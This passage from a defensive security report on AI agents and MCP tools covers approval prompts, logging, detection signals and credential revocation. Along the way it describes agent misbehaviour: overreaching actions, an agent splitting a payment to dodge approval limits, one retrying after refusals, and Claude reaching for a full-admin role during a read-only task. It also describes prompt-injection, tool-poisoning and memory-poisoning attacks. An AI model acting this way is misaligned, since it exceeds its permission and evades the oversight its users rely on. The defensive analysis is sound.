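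Anthropic also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews each tool call, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

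Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different testers, and those who clicked through more prompts may have been less careful from the start.

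People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money.

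The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, about 60 per cent. That was 14.5 percentage points more than the model's review let through and 20.1 points more than people who approved each action, which implies about 40 per cent for those people. People who approved each action therefore did slightly better than the model, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The prompts in Yan's study described everyday consequences in plain language, and overreach was common, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many harmless ones.

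Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

Approval prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, does not show what the script will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a developer said that after they refused several requests, the agent tried another approach.

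Approval protects only against the effects it covers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack in which an agent split a payment into small pieces, each below the amount that required approval. The attack succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total and never succeeded when there was one.

The invented firm should therefore reserve human approval for rare and serious actions, such as changing permissions. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, although its classifier once stopped Claude from using a role with full administrative control. Staff had asked Claude only to set up read-only access to billing records.

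### What to log

MITRE recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, the agent's intermediate steps, the data and tools it used, any installation commands, and the agent's identity (AML.M0024). An investigator also needs to know who or what prompted each action and which credential the agent used.

| Record | Entry for the support agent | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | The support agent and the number of this run | Separates its actions from those of other programs |
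| User or triggering event | The ticket number | Shows whether a task called for the action |
| Tool, version and inputs | The reply tool, its release and the recipient | Finds every call through a version that proves harmful |
| Credential | An identifier, never the credential itself | Shows what to revoke |
| Result | Whether the call succeeded and how much data it returned | Helps estimate the loss |

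A log of full inputs and outputs may contain keys and customers' data, so it needs protection. The company also has to combine logs from different places because, as Krakauer and Schaad point out, a server can reliably record its own activity but cannot follow an attack through other servers. Metere's log records which tools the host refused, but none of its four event types includes the user.

### Telling misuse from normal work

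The incidents described earlier and MITRE's guidance on agent memory suggest several signals.

| Signal | Why normal work rarely produces it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A request outside the agent's job, such as a vault secret | The support agent's job is fixed | The agent has a broad or changing job |
| A credential used from an unfamiliar machine | The agent runs at known addresses | The intruder controls the agent's own machine |
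| A call with no matching ticket or task | Genuine work has a cause | A hostile ticket is the cause |
| New keys, accounts or application secrets | Few agents manage access | The agent's job is administration |
| Frequent changes that the agent makes to its own memory | Preferences usually change slowly | One change is enough for the attacker |

Request speed is a weaker signal, because legitimate agents also make many requests quickly. Klue's intruder made nearly 1,000 requests in 15 minutes, which was unusual for that service but might be normal for an agent preparing a report.

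A signal that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the firm's agents make 10,000 calls a day, ten of them hostile, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of hostile calls but goes off for 1 per cent of normal ones. It will flag nine hostile calls and about 100 normal ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. If software revoked access after every alarm, it would interrupt legitimate work about 100 times a day.

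Narrow permissions make detection easier. Once the support agent has no reason to open the vault, a single attempt is a strong warning, even if the cloud account refuses it. The firm can safely automate the agent's suspension after such an attempt and have staff review less certain signals.

### Revoking access in order

The firm should stop the affected agent first and then revoke its access in the order below. It should issue replacement credentials last, because a harmful tool that is still installed could steal them.

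1. **Keys.** Disable the exposed key and every key that the intruder could have read with it. Then look for new keys and accounts that the intruder created.
2. **Grants.** Withdraw the application's OAuth grant at the service that issued it. Changing the user's password may leave the grant in place.
3. **Sessions.** End web logins, gateway sessions and temporary cloud credentials, which may outlast the key or password that created them. On AWS, an administrator can deny requests from a role's sessions that began before a chosen time.
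4. **Tool versions.** Remove the harmful version from every machine and return to the last approved one. An inventory of the components in each AI system, which MITRE recommends (AML.M0023), shows where to look.
5. **Memory.** Quarantine suspicious entries or restore an earlier version. MITRE's guidance (AML.M0031) is to record the source of every memory update and keep a history of known good versions, without which staff may have to erase everything.

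Metere's design has a gap at the fourth step. A server's signed document has no expiry date of its own, and the host cannot check online whether a signing key has been revoked. In strict mode the host also locks its list of trusted keys at startup, so removing a compromised key appears to require a restart.

### Thirty minutes against five

Suppose the firm takes 30 minutes from the first suspicious sign-in to finish revoking access. That would be quick for many companies, since Help Net Security's article on leaked GitHub secrets warns against handling exposed keys through a ticket queue and a weekly change window.

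The victim of the five-minute theft from Azure Key Vault could first have seen it at the sign-in, so a 30-minute response would have left the thief more than 25 minutes to copy data. The Drift intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

The same response would work well against a slower attack. If an intruder reached privileged access two and a half hours after the first suspicious sign-in, which would fit the FBI's figure of under three hours, the firm could finish revoking credentials two hours before the intruder gained that access. To do so, it would have to notice the first suspicious sign-in rather than a later step.

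Prevention therefore has to limit what an attacker can do before anyone responds. Rate limits can help. If the support agent could read only one vault secret every ten minutes, an attacker would get about three secrets in 30 minutes instead of all 30. Four of the 30 are cloud keys, so three secrets chosen at random would include at least one about 36 per cent of the time (1 − 26/30 × 25/29 × 24/28). But an attacker who can read the secrets' names would take the cloud keys first. Removing the agent's access to the vault protects all 30 secrets however long the response takes.

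### Who should defend against each threat

Two papers, one by Rostamzadeh and colleagues and one by Krakauer and Schaad, try to assign MCP threats to the people best placed to stop them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues divide 49 attacks among six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the server, the network connection, and the registries that distribute tools. They also name a second layer that can limit the damage if the first fails.

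Krakauer and Schaad sort OWASP's ten main MCP risks by who can deal with the cause. They assign five to the server's author and two to a gateway that the operator runs. They conclude that the other three require changes to the protocol.

| Threat | Rostamzadeh and colleagues | Krakauer and Schaad |
|---|---|---|
| Weak server login | Server author | Server author |
| Stolen tokens | Maker of the host application | Server author |
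| Poisoned tool descriptions | Registry | Protocol designers |
| Hostile text that redirects the agent | Model provider | Protocol designers |
| Missing logs | Not among the 49 attacks | Operator |

The disagreements arise partly because Krakauer and Schaad take the server author's point of view and leave out defences in the host and client. An operator who connects another company's client to a third company's server controls neither, but can still choose the permissions, the approved tools and the gateway.

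Rostamzadeh and colleagues then compared the attacks with 13 existing defences. Eleven address tool poisoning, but none covers poisoned messages between agents, which ATLAS also omits. No defence covers more than 38 per cent of the attacks assigned to the host application.

The researchers did not run the defences, so these figures show only whether each defence is designed to deal with an attack. The figures also contain errors. According to the text, only MCP-Gateway covers any attacks on the network connection, but the table lists 25 per cent coverage for two other defences.

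Krakauer and Schaad observed controls in use only on the file-transfer server, where one or both of them took part in the work. The study did not test gateway controls, because the server's developers left those to customers. Krakauer and Schaad treat that decision as confirmation that gateways are the operator's job, but it shows only what one company chose to do.

### The five ways in and the controls

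The marks in this table are for controls that a company has set up properly. Most of the marks are judgements about what the control would have changed in a known incident, which is weaker evidence than a test.

| Control | Leaked credential | Exposed AI service | Delegated access | Hidden instructions | Malicious tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limits: the Azure thief needed permission to read the vault | Limits: METR's stolen key only ran models | Limits: a Vercel employee had granted "Allow All" | Limits: Cline's agent had few permissions, but a shared cache offered a way round them | Limits: no help against Postmark's copied emails |
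| Approved and pinned tools | No effect: the Azure thief signed in directly | No effect: METR's attacker used the dashboard's own agent | No effect: the Drift thief queried Salesforce directly | Limits: Metere's host refused unapproved tools, but approved ones still worked | Blocks a harmful update such as Postmark's; no effect on a tool that was harmful when approved |
| Segmentation and outbound limits | No effect: the ConnectWise intruders signed in from their own address | Blocks, if strangers cannot reach the service, as they could reach OpenClaw's panels | No effect: the Drift data left from Salesforce | Limits: researchers sent keys out in a code upload to GitHub | Limits: could stop LiteLLM's upload but not Postmark's emails |
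| Withheld tools and checked data | No effect: the Azure thief did not use the victim's agent | No effect: METR's attacker gave the agent orders as its user | No effect: the Drift thief did not use the chatbot | Limits: researchers got past GitHub's scan for secrets | Limits: fixed formats reject fake errors, but Postmark's results looked normal |
| Confirmation by a person | No effect: the Azure sign-in needed no approval | No effect: one OpenClaw flaw let attackers turn confirmation off | No effect: the Drift tokens needed no new consent | Limits: Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | No effect on altered code: Postmark's tool calls looked normal |
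| Logging and revocation | Limits: 30 minutes is too slow for the five-minute theft | Limits: METR's attacker had about three weeks | Limits: copying through Klue lasted over six hours in some networks | Limits: Cline deleted the wrong token | Limits: Postmark's update was out for nine days before Snyk's warning |
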